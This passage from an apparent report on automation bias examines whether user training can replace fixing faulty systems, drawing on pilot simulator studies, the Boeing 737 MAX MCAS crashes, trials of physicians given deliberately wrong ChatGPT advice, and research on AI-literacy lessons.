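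One reply is that the Berlin training was too uniform. Each group practised with a single kind of failure, and people may learn more general skills from varied, unpredictable practice. The best support comes from a Dutch experiment in which 20 airline pilots learned to handle an unfamiliar propeller aircraft with uneven engine thrust. Ten were told in advance which failure was coming and practised it repeatedly before moving on to the next. The other ten met the failures in mixed order and were not told what to expect the first time. The wind, the timing and the side affected also varied for them. All 20 then had to land after an engine had lost most of its power and the rudder most of its effect, a combination neither group had practised. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice.

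That is a striking result for about half an hour of flying. But the same pilots also faced a problem unrelated to their practice, in which the airspeed indicator fell further and further below the true speed, and the groups handled it about equally well. The researchers included this test to check that the groups were comparable, not to measure how far the training generalised, and with ten pilots in each group it could have missed a modest benefit. Still, this problem was more like an aid's error than the other one was, because an instrument was displaying false information and the pilots had to notice by comparing it with others. Varied practice seems to have taught them principles of flying with uneven thrust that they could apply in a new situation, but not a general alertness to things going wrong.

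An experiment with autopilots comes closer to the Berlin question. In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *The Effectiveness of Simulating Active Problem Solving in Pilot Training*, van Leeuwen (2020) divided 20 private pilots into two groups and gave both the same five failures in a simulator. One group learned about each failure and the correct procedure beforehand. The other had to work out what was wrong and received the explanation only after trying. The test contained four new failures and two the pilots had already met.

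In one of the new failures, satellite positioning stopped working without warning, and the autopilot flew straight past the point where it should have turned. The pilots could have switched to navigating by radio beacons. Three of the ten who had practised solving problems ended up in the wrong place because they did not switch, compared with five of the ten who had learned procedures. But when a blocked air sensor froze the altitude display, the pilots who had learned procedures found the best remaining autopilot setting sooner. Across all the new failures, the problem-solving group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

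Van Leeuwen suggests that two hours of training was too short and that the pilots differed too much in age and experience for a small effect to show. The problem-solving group also solved only 42 per cent of the training scenarios unaided, so they may have had too few successes to learn from. In *Using problem-based exploratory training to improve pilot understanding of autopilot functions*, van Leeuwen, Landman and colleagues (2024) enlarged the design to 45 pilots and added a group who diagnosed failures with some guidance but no advance knowledge of them.

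None of the experiments described here trained one group on both missed alarms and false diagnoses and then tested it on another kind of failure, which is the evidence needed to support the reply. Somebody who has seen an aid fail in several unrelated ways would plausibly start to check all of its functions. The study of Dutch pilots suggests a more limited benefit, that varied practice helps people apply a lesson to new versions of a problem that the trainers already understand and can reproduce in a simulator.

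## The Boeing 737 MAX: pilot procedures in place of a corrected system

Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Within days, the evidence pointed to a flight-control function called MCAS. Airlines kept flying passengers on the MAX and relied on pilots to contain the fault while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after the same function misfired, killing 157 people.

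These accidents bear on whether training can replace correction because Boeing and the US regulator first treated trained pilots as the safeguard against the system's errors, then corrected the system after that safeguard failed. They are not examples of automation bias in the strict sense, because both crews fought the software.

### How one sensor could push the nose down repeatedly

MCAS stands for Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, mounted higher and further forward. According to the US regulator's review of the redesigned aircraft (FAA, 2020), these engines made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow in some unusual situations, such as near a stall. MCAS made the column feel heavier by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, so that the nose tended to drop. It operated only when a pilot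 was flying by hand, the flaps were retracted, and the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, passed a threshold.

The aircraft had two sensors for that angle, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds. A pilot could stop or reverse the movement with the electric trim switch on the control wheel. But releasing the switch reset MCAS, which moved the stabiliser again five seconds later if the sensor reading was still high. Each movement started from the stabiliser's current position, so movements that the pilot did not fully reverse added up. To end the cycle, the crew had to flip two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor, and then adjust the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand.

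People at Boeing noticed both weaknesses during development, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. In December 2015, an engineer asked whether a single failed sensor could mislead MCAS. In June 2016, a test pilot found that MCAS kept undoing his adjustments. Participants in a review meeting decided against a redesign to deal with false readings. Boeing later told the committee that its experts had expected crews to manage the problem with "well-understood piloting techniques and procedures". More than two years before the first crash, Boeing was thus relying on pilots instead of correcting the system.

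### The four-second assumption

Boeing expected pilots to treat an unwanted MCAS movement as a runaway stabiliser, a fault they had already memorised a procedure for. FAA guidance assumed that pilots would recognise such a fault and respond within about four seconds. An international panel of regulators later looked for studies supporting the guidance on reaction times and found none.

Boeing also had evidence against the assumption. In a simulator test in 2012, one of its pilots dealt with the runaway in about four seconds, with help from a colleague. Another took more than ten seconds and judged the result "catastrophic", which in certification means the probable loss of the aircraft. An engineer then asked whether training and knowledge of the system would make pilots quick enough, or whether Boeing should assume that some would be too slow. In its internal documents, Boeing settled on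 a less severe rating, on the condition that pilots were trained to recognise the runaway and worked as a team. Six versions of those documents recorded the danger of a ten-second response. The committee found no sign that Boeing had given any of them to the FAA.

Airline pilots received no training in MCAS. Boeing left it out of the flight crew manual and the table of differences between the MAX and the previous 737. From the start, Boeing had also aimed to spare airlines the expense of simulator sessions for pilots switching to the MAX. The safety case therefore relied on a user-side safeguard that Boeing had not put in place.

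The tests behind the rating were also too easy. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigators at the NTSB, reports that Boeing simulated the stabiliser's movement but not the faulty sensor that would cause it. In a real failure, the same bad reading set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and made the captain's speed and altitude readings disagree with the first officer's. Pilots in the air therefore faced several alarms that pointed to different checklists, instead of the single problem tested in the simulator.

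### A reminder instead of a fix

The aircraft that crashed as Lion Air 610 had shown the same fault on its previous flight, with a different crew. Those pilots countered several nose-down movements before the captain used the cutout switches to turn off the trim motor. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he switched it off for the rest of the flight and the crew trimmed by hand to their destination. The Lion Air 610 crew countered more than 20 movements in about six minutes, but they did not fully reverse the last few and never completed the cutout procedure.

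The FAA concluded from the flight that landed safely that an average crew with no prior awareness of the fault could work out what was happening and deal with it using existing procedures. This was optimistic, because one crew's success is weak evidence about the average crew, and the next crew had already met the same fault and lost the aircraft.

On 7 November 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive that expanded the runaway stabiliser procedure. The directive described the signs of a faulty sensor, including repeated nose-down movements, and instructed crews to leave the switches in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. It was an interim measure, and the FAA had also instructed Boeing to address the software. Later that month, Boeing officials told American Airlines pilots that the fix might take about six weeks. In the meantime, the fleet grew by nearly 150 aircraft, to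 387.

At the same meeting, a Boeing official rejected the criticism that MCAS depended on a single sensor, arguing that the function and the trained pilot "are part of the system". The pilots replied that the Lion Air crew had not known MCAS existed. That objection is hard to answer, because a pilot who has never heard of a function has to diagnose its failure from scratch, a problem that a second sensor would not have. Yet in January 2019 Boeing wrote to the FAA that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the pilots' documents remained valid.

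### The regulator's own estimate

In early December 2018, the FAA projected that if MCAS was not corrected, there would be 15.4 fatal crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet, even with the emergency directive in force (The Columbian, *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*). The projection assumed an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft. The House committee's staff said it covered 30 years, while *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (Marco Eagle, 2019) gives about 45. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the committee, said he knew of no other certified airliner with such a forecast.

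The FAA expected the software fix by July 2019, and the forecast risk looks much smaller over so short a time, so it could seem tolerable. If 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, 15.4 crashes would come to about one for every 9,400 years of flying by a single aircraft. A fleet of 387 would accumulate about 230 such years between the analysis and July, so the chance of another crash before the fix was between 2 and 3 per cent. This calculation simplifies by spreading the crashes evenly, and the FAA may not have reasoned this way.

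The result depended on a guess about pilots. According to DeFazio in AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), the FAA assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly within 10 seconds amid the alarms. In the harm formula, that sets the share of errors the user fails to catch at 1 per cent. By March 2019, three crews had faced the fault on the flights that the NTSB examined, and two had lost the aircraft. Three flights are far too few to establish a rate, but if one crew in three failed, rather than one in 100, the same arithmetic would give about 0.8 crashes before July, which is close to what happened.

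Stephen Dickson, who became head of the FAA after the crashes, would not call the decision to keep the MAX flying a mistake. But he conceded, CJME reported, that it "did not achieve the result that it needed to achieve".

### What the Ethiopian crew did

The crew of Flight 302 had an advantage over the Lion Air pilots, because the emergency directive had been in force for four months. Shortly after take-off, the captain's sensor jumped to 59 degrees above the other one. The stick shaker started, and the speeds and altitudes shown on the two pilots' displays no longer matched. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain partly reversed the movement. When MCAS pushed the nose down again, he reversed that movement fully, but the aircraft was still out of balance from the first. The pilots then discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data are consistent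 with their having used them.

That stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser tilted, so the pilots had to keep pulling hard to hold the aircraft level. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, the first officer tried to trim by hand and found that it did not work. The engines had stayed at take-off power, and the faster a 737 flies, the harder the trim wheel can be to turn. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder captured two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that the crew had turned the motor back on. Five seconds later MCAS moved the stabiliser again, and the aircraft dived.

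Investigators disagree about how much of this to attribute to the crew. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023) reports that Ethiopian investigators blamed Boeing alone and called the dive "unrecoverable". French and American investigators agreed that MCAS had caused the nose-down movements but criticised the Ethiopian report for neglecting the crew's actions. The Americans argued in their published comments that a crew following the procedures of the time could have recovered. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that the French and American agencies also accused the Ethiopians of ignoring or suppressing information from the flight recorders.

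The causes of the Lion Air 610 crash are less disputed. Indonesia's final report lists nine contributing factors. DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) names inadequate pilot training among them, along with design faults and a bad sensor.

The dispute matters less for judging the safeguard than for assigning blame. Even if the French and American investigators are right that a good crew could have saved Flight 302, the directive depended on nearly every crew doing so on the first attempt, close to the ground and with several alarms sounding. The NTSB had written in 2019 that designers should limit the consequences of any human error. That is compatible with its position on Flight 302, because a pilot can make an avoidable mistake in an aircraft that should have tolerated it.

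### Which changes would have been enough

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and cleared it to fly again 20 months later, after Boeing changed both the system and the training. The table sorts the main changes. Its last column is an inference from the flight data and the FAA's description of each change.

| Change | Type | Likely effect on the two accident flights if made alone |
|---|---|---|
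| MCAS compares both sensors and shuts down if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees | System | MCAS would not have pushed the nose down |
| MCAS can act only once each time the angle of attack rises | System | One nose-down movement instead of a series |
| A limit on how far MCAS can move the stabiliser in total | System | Pilots could have held the aircraft level with the control column |
| An alert on every aircraft when the sensors disagree | System, but relies on the crew | A better clue to the fault, with MCAS still acting |
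| Eight new or revised emergency procedures | Procedure | Clearer steps for a crew that chose the right checklist in time |
| Ground lessons and simulator sessions | Training | Faster recognition and practice at recovering, with MCAS still acting |

Comparing the two sensors would have stopped MCAS on both flights on its own, because the readings differed by about 20 degrees on one flight and 59 on the other. The comparison would not help if both sensors were wrong by a similar amount. MCAS also continues to work from one sensor if the aircraft detects an electrical failure in the other, so a wrong reading from the remaining sensor could still activate it. The FAA considers a second failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and the other two changes would limit the damage. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* remarks on how little Boeing had to change in MCAS to make a false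 activation harmless.

Training alone could plausibly have saved Lion Air 610. The previous crew had shown that the procedure worked, and the accident pilots reversed MCAS many times, which showed they had the time and skill to keep the aircraft flying for a while. They did not diagnose the failure correctly, which a simulator session on it could have taught them to do. The case is less clear for Flight 302, whose crew apparently found the right switches but used them while the aircraft was still badly out of trim. The revised procedure addresses this by requiring pilots to memorise steps for speed control and electric trimming, and a crew that had practised it might have survived. Across a large fleet, though, safety would still have depended on the crew's response to each sensor failure, and some crews would have been too slow.

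The system changes did not remove the need for training. A faulty sensor can still shake the captain's control column and produce false speed readings, and pilots have to recognise the fault and keep control of the aircraft. But the redesign stops MCAS from pushing the aircraft towards the ground in response, so they have time to solve the problem.

The FAA's explicit aim was that safety after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system should no longer depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure. The EU AI Act similarly ranks design before training. The FAA and Boeing also tested the new design on four airline crews, who each faced at least four of seven failure scenarios without instructions on what to do. These tests were far more realistic than the original ones. But testing four crews cannot show that 99 in 100 will cope, which is a good reason to prefer a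 design that doesn't rely on the crew's response.

### What airline training does well

Pilot training can still be effective. *Flight Simulator Training Effectiveness* (Hays et al., 1992), a review of 26 experiments, found that jet pilots who trained in both a simulator and the aircraft consistently did better than those who trained only in the aircraft. Simulators also let pilots practise emergencies that would be too dangerous to create in flight. The Dutch experiment with uneven engine thrust showed that even half an hour of varied practice can help considerably.

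Training helps most when the emergency resembles the practice. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies that they were required to practise regularly. When the emergencies were presented as in training, the pilots responded appropriately and in similar ways. When the same emergencies came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied widely. The pilots knew what to do once they had identified the emergency, but routine training had given them little practice in identifying it. This was even harder for the MAX crews, because their emergency did not look like the runaway stabiliser they had learned about.

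Automation can also weaken the skills pilots need when it fails, some more than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Those who reported more mind-wandering while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

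The study tested 16 pilots at one point in their careers, so it cannot show how fast each skill fades or that wandering thoughts cause the loss. But its results suggest that refresher training should focus on noticing that an instrument is wrong and working out what follows. The MAX emergency required this skill, which fades, whereas extra hours of hand-flying would mostly exercise a skill that lasts. Pilots can practise spotting faulty instruments in a simulator, provided the instructor does not announce the fault.

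### How far the case applies to AI

MCAS was a simple function with a fixed rule. Engineers could trace its failure to one input and test the repaired version against a short list of faults. No comparable list exists for a chatbot, and developers have no fix for flattery as simple as adding a second sensor. Boeing's easy repair of MCAS is therefore no evidence that correcting an AI model will be easy. The case is a reason not to rely on users when a dependable repair is available, but not otherwise.

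The users also differ. Airlines select their pilots, regulators license them, and both require them to train in simulators throughout their careers. Most people who use an AI assistant have had no training in it and will never take a test. If a written reminder did not reliably protect professionals from mistakes, a warning under a chat window is unlikely to protect the public. However, the MAX pilots had only seconds or minutes to respond, under physical strain. Someone reading a chatbot's answer can usually take time to check a source, even the next day, so they may catch errors they would miss under that pressure.

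Between the two crashes, pilots received only weak training, consisting of a revised procedure on paper and no required simulator practice with MCAS. The second crash is strong evidence against relying on a reminder while a dangerous fault remains in service. It is much weaker evidence about what thorough practice could have achieved, because Boeing and the FAA introduced that practice only after they had corrected the software.

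## Physicians trained in AI literacy and given wrong advice

Unlike the 737 MAX pilots, who had no training in the function that failed, the 44 physicians in a 2025 trial in Pakistan had each taken 20 hours of lessons on AI systems like the one that then misled them. This is the most direct medical trial of whether AI literacy protects people from a chatbot's errors, but it had no comparison group of untrained physicians, so it can't show how much the lessons helped.

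### The trial in Pakistan

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at Lahore University of Management Sciences, and colleagues describe the trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, later published in the journal NEJM AI. The lessons covered what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate their output critically. According to the trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the lessons had to include hands-on practice.

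The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Each case came with a ChatGPT-4o recommendation, which they could consult or ignore, and they could also use their usual reference sources. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six. According to the registration, these errors were "subtle yet clinically significant", and trained doctors should be able to identify them. Three physicians who did not know which advice each participant had received scored the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps proposed.

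| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because three of the second group's six cases came with unaltered advice. If both groups did equally well on those three, the whole gap arose in the other three. Physicians would then have made the right first choice in about 62 per cent of the cases with planted errors, instead of about 90 per cent. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the errors had no effect on the rest, they lowered the rate of correct first choices on the flawed cases by roughly 40 percentage points among those who did consult it.

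### What the design leaves open

The trial shows that wrong advice still does considerable harm after 20 hours of instruction. Because every participant had taken the lessons, it doesn't show how much harm the instruction prevented. Untrained physicians might have done no worse, or they might have followed nearly every planted error. Sánchez (2026) also concludes, in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, that the trial neither measures the effect of training nor shows that training is ineffective.

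The trial also had no group working without AI. The comparison group received good AI advice, so the gap between the groups combines the loss of correct help with the harm done by wrong advice. Only the harm from wrong advice, as when a doctor abandons a correct diagnosis because of it, leaves doctors worse off than they would be without AI.

An earlier study of electronic prescribing did include people working unaided. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine fictional patients. Each patient's list included one medicine that was dangerous for that patient. In some scenarios the software warned about it, and in others the students knew there would be no warnings. In the rest, the software failed to warn about the dangerous medicine and falsely warned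 about a safe one. The researchers told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and to always double-check them in the drug reference, which they could open from the alert.

| Alerts | Missed the dangerous medicine | Withheld the safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Wrong alerts were therefore much worse than no alerts, even though participants were told to check. That instruction is much less than a course, and a similar NASA briefing that ordered students to verify every directive also failed. Interruptions and longer lists of medicines made no clear difference, which counts against the idea that people defer to an aid mainly when they are overloaded.

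The same figures also show how useful the alerts were when they were right. If the students behaved the same way however often the software failed, the software would have to fail in about a third of all scenarios before the students made more of these two errors with it than without it.

### Wrong advice from any source

In a reply to the Pakistani trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. The trial cannot rule this out, because Qazi and colleagues did not give another group the same errors attributed to a colleague or a textbook. Sánchez describes an experiment that supports the objection. The same incorrect advice reduced physicians' diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI system or a human expert.

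The objection is a good reason to use the term "automation bias" carefully, since it means relying on an aid's output instead of checking for oneself. A physician who weighs a plausible but wrong argument and finds it convincing did check, but failed to catch the error, and a low score can result from either failure. But a hospital deciding whether 20 hours of lessons is enough protection needs to know how many errors get past its doctors, whatever the psychological cause.

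If the problem is how doctors take advice in general, lessons on how language models work are unlikely to help much. Doctors would do better to practise checking recommendations from any source against the patient's findings. However, a widely used model can repeat a mistake to thousands of doctors, while a colleague's mistake usually reaches a few patients. Correcting the model once could therefore do more good than teaching each doctor to spot the error.

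Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI system when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. That supports asking doctors to commit to a diagnosis first, as some do when reading mammograms. A course could teach this habit, but software could enforce it by withholding the AI's suggestion until the doctor has entered a diagnosis.

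### How far expertise protects

Twenty hours of lessons about AI is very little compared with years of practice at the medical task itself. Dratsch and colleagues tested how far such practice protects people. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed that the rating suggested for each image came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the results:

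| Radiologists | Correct rating, right suggestion | Correct rating, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups' accuracy differed by no more than three points when the suggestion was right, but by 26 points when it was wrong. A hospital tracking its radiologists' accuracy with a good aid would see almost no difference between a novice and a veteran until the aid failed. Even the veterans gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. A smaller simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found that seniority was strongly protective among 20 trainee radiologists, who judged written cases rather than images.

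These results seem to conflict with the aviation research, in which more experienced pilots were more prone to automation bias. The two groups may have had different kinds of experience. Airline pilots spend years with automation that is nearly always right, while these radiologists had mostly learned by reading images themselves. If so, skill at the task protects people from automation bias, while long exposure to a reliable aid makes them more prone to it. Testing this would require an experiment that varied skill and exposure separately.

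Expertise also did not prevent omission errors in a study of ten experienced readers from the British breast-screening service. For cancers that the AI system had missed, their median detection rate was 71 per cent without the system and 39 per cent with it. The sample was small, and the researchers deliberately included many cases that the system had got wrong.

Neither mammogram study shows how much harm automation bias does in real screening, where errors are much rarer and the readers' decisions affect patients. The MASAI trial in Sweden gives better evidence. It randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard screening, and reduced the reading workload by 44 per cent. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds were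 no more common with AI support. The readers may well have followed some wrong suggestions, but any harm from this was smaller than the benefit of the right ones.

That depends on the aid being accurate, which clinicians are badly placed to judge because they see its output one patient at a time. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program called the Epic Sepsis Model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. According to Sánchez, an evaluation covering 38,455 hospital stays found that the program missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. A doctor might notice the false alarms but could not calculate the miss rate from a single ward. Training clinicians to be vigilant would not have revealed the miss rate, because finding it required testing the system.

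### The missing comparison with untrained users

To measure the effect of AI literacy, researchers would have to train a random half of a group of physicians and then give all of them advice containing the same planted errors. Sánchez searched four databases in the summer of 2026 and cites only one randomised trial that bears on whether training protects physicians, the trial in Pakistan.

The teaching exercise in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) also had no untrained group. All 185 second-year medical students received a lecture on what AI can and can't do, followed by a case to diagnose. They ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Sixty-five became more accurate, 26 became less accurate and 94 did not change. The weakest students improved most, but people who start with a low score tend to do better on a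 second attempt anyway.

Hayden and colleagues conclude that students did not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence, because those who got better and those who got worse both rated the chatbot as more influential than the other students did. But students rated how much the chatbot had influenced them, not whether the influence helped, so a student who changed a right answer to a wrong one on its advice and called it influential was reporting accurately. The 26 who got worse are better evidence of overreliance, and they had all just heard a lecture on the chatbot's limitations.

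Comparing two separate trials may not fill the gap. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 American physicians on six cases in late 2023. The median score was 76 per cent for those with access to GPT-4, which is now long out of date, and 74 per cent for those with conventional resources alone. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a similar trial by the Lahore team, in which all 58 physicians had taken 20 hours of lessons. The average score was 71.4 per cent with GPT-4o and 42.6 per cent without it.

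The lack of a course in the American trial may explain why AI helped physicians in Lahore but not there. Other differences may also explain it, because the American physicians without AI already scored 74 per cent, which left much less room for improvement, and the models and countries differed. The Lahore trial randomised access to the chatbot and not the training, so it is good evidence that trained physicians benefit from AI, but it doesn't show how much they would have benefited without training.

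The same researchers then tested a change to what physicians see. For *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a traffic-light colour and the average of scores from three AI models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than physicians who saw only the recommendations. The confidence interval was 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be slight or about as large as the harm in the first trial.

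Unlike the "Verify" label in the NASA experiments, the traffic light showed physicians which recommendations to doubt. It may work less well outside the laboratory, because the researchers planted the errors and the other models were not especially likely to make the same ones. In practice, models trained on similar data may make the same error, and the light would then be green beside a wrong diagnosis.

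### When the system is better than its user

A user can correct an AI system only by knowing something it has missed, and AI systems now often diagnose better than the doctors who would have to correct them. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses and debate them before settling on one. The company announced it in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

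An earlier version, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), describes how the test turns 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into simulated encounters. The doctor or AI system decides which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis, and a separate language model reveals the findings on request.

Park (2026), in the Korean outlet iNews24, reports that MAI-DxO was right in 83 per cent of these cases. Physicians who could use textbooks and internet searches were right in 36 per cent, and those without references in 22 per cent. On cases from American emergency departments, MAI-DxO was right in 80 per cent and physicians in 47 per cent. The physicians were generalists, and TechCrunch objected that hospitals would refer the hardest cases to specialists or a team. That could account for some of the gap on the first set of cases,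 but it explains less of the gap on the emergency cases, because generalists routinely see emergency patients. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish whether patients would do better. Microsoft has begun a study with patients at a Boston hospital.

Other comparisons show the same pattern with smaller gaps. In an emergency-room study reported in Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026), an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67 per cent of cases, compared with 55 per cent for physicians. Even in the 2023 trial, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92 per cent, so most of its advantage disappeared when physicians used it.

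Teaching doctors to be generally suspicious of a system this good does harm. Suppose that MAI-DxO diagnoses 100 of the hard cases, getting 83 right, and a doctor reviews the results. After a course on AI's failings, the doctor rejects one diagnosis in five, at random, and substitutes their own, which is right 36 per cent of the time. The doctor rejects about 17 of the 83 correct diagnoses and replaces about 11 of those with wrong ones. The doctor also rejects three or four of the 17 incorrect diagnoses and corrects about one. Patients end up with nine or ten fewer correct diagnoses than if nobody had reviewed the results.

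Review helps only if the doctor can tell which diagnoses to reject:

change in correct diagnoses = wrong diagnoses rejected × chance the doctor's own is right − right diagnoses rejected × chance the doctor's own is wrong

With these figures, the doctor would have to be about nine times as likely to reject a wrong diagnosis as a right one to break even, or about four and a half times as likely on the emergency cases. A course that makes doctors more suspicious of everything raises both rejection rates together and leaves the ratio between them unchanged.

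The calculation makes the pessimistic assumption that doctors do no better than usual on the cases where the system fails. In the Lahore trial of GPT-4o, physicians outperformed the model in 31 per cent of cases. According to LUMS, the university where Qazi works, those cases involved warning signs and contextual factors that the model seemed to have missed. A doctor who doubts a diagnosis can also order another test or ask a specialist instead of guessing. This takes time and money but loses fewer right answers.

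Research on doctors and AI working together suggests that such advantages seldom outweigh the losses. Medical Economics describes an analysis which found that when AI alone outperformed people, adding a person to check its work significantly lowered performance. It also cites research showing that people tend to override algorithms even after hearing that the algorithms are more accurate, and that this tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. Training physicians to distrust AI would reinforce a habit that many of them already have.

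A less able user can sometimes still add something to the model's work. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a language model made more accurate diagnoses than either the model alone or students without it. Doctors can most plausibly add information. In the simulations, the AI system received accurate findings on request, but on a ward somebody has to examine the patient, notice what the patient leaves out and enter it all correctly. Training doctors to check what information the system received, and whether its diagnosis fits facts that only they know, demands less of them than training them to diagnose better than the system.

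### Losing the skill that checking requires

Even this more modest kind of checking needs clinical skill, and using AI may erode that skill. The main evidence is a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues. Four centres in Poland had introduced software that highlights possible adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without the software, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors performed all 1,443 procedures and found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the earlier ones and 22.4 per cent of the later ones.

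If the software caused that fall, experienced doctors lost about a fifth of their unaided detection rate within months. But Sánchez points out that the study was not randomized, so seasonal variation, other changes over time or a different mix of patients could explain the result. The mix of patients is a particular worry because, once the software was available, the procedures done without it may no longer have been typical. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors, but they could adjust only for what they had measured. The study was also too short to show whether any loss lasts.

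The loss has to be weighed against the extra adenomas found when the software is on. In two randomised trials, similar software raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma by about 9 and 14 percentage points. Assuming the smaller gain and the full six-point loss, a hospital would find more adenomas overall if it used the software in more than about 40 per cent of procedures. This estimate is rough because the trials and the Polish study involved different hospitals.

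Deskilling is more serious for a hospital that relies on its doctors to catch the software's errors. In the harm formula, it gradually raises the share of errors that users miss, and this goes unnoticed while the software works. A single course, however good, cannot prevent that, because doctors lose the skill through their daily work afterwards. Sánchez proposes that hospitals evaluate regular audits of unaided competence as a safety indicator. Audits would measure the skill but not maintain it. Turning the software off for some patients would let doctors practise, but they would miss adenomas in those patients. Practising on recorded procedures with known findings would avoid that harm.

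## Short AI-literacy lessons for pupils and the public

Few people outside a profession will take 20 hours of lessons about AI, as the physicians in Lahore did. Schools and public campaigns usually have to rely on a page of text, a few short videos or an afternoon's workshop. Unlike the Lahore trial, most experiments on such lessons include a group that received no lesson, so researchers can measure what the teaching changed. Several also count how often people reject right answers, which the NASA researchers did not do.

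### Lessons for users of earlier decision aids

Before chatbots became common, researchers tested lessons on people using simpler systems that made one kind of prediction. *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (Chiang and Yin, 2022) studied lessons about machine learning (ML), the method by which these systems learn from examples. It concluded that tutorials in a suitable form "can help some people rely on ML models more appropriately". A year earlier, the same two researchers had taught people that a model can do worse on data unlike the data it learned from. This told people where to expect errors, which is more useful than knowing only that errors occur. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) reports that this brief lesson reduced overreliance on the model's predictions for unfamiliar data.

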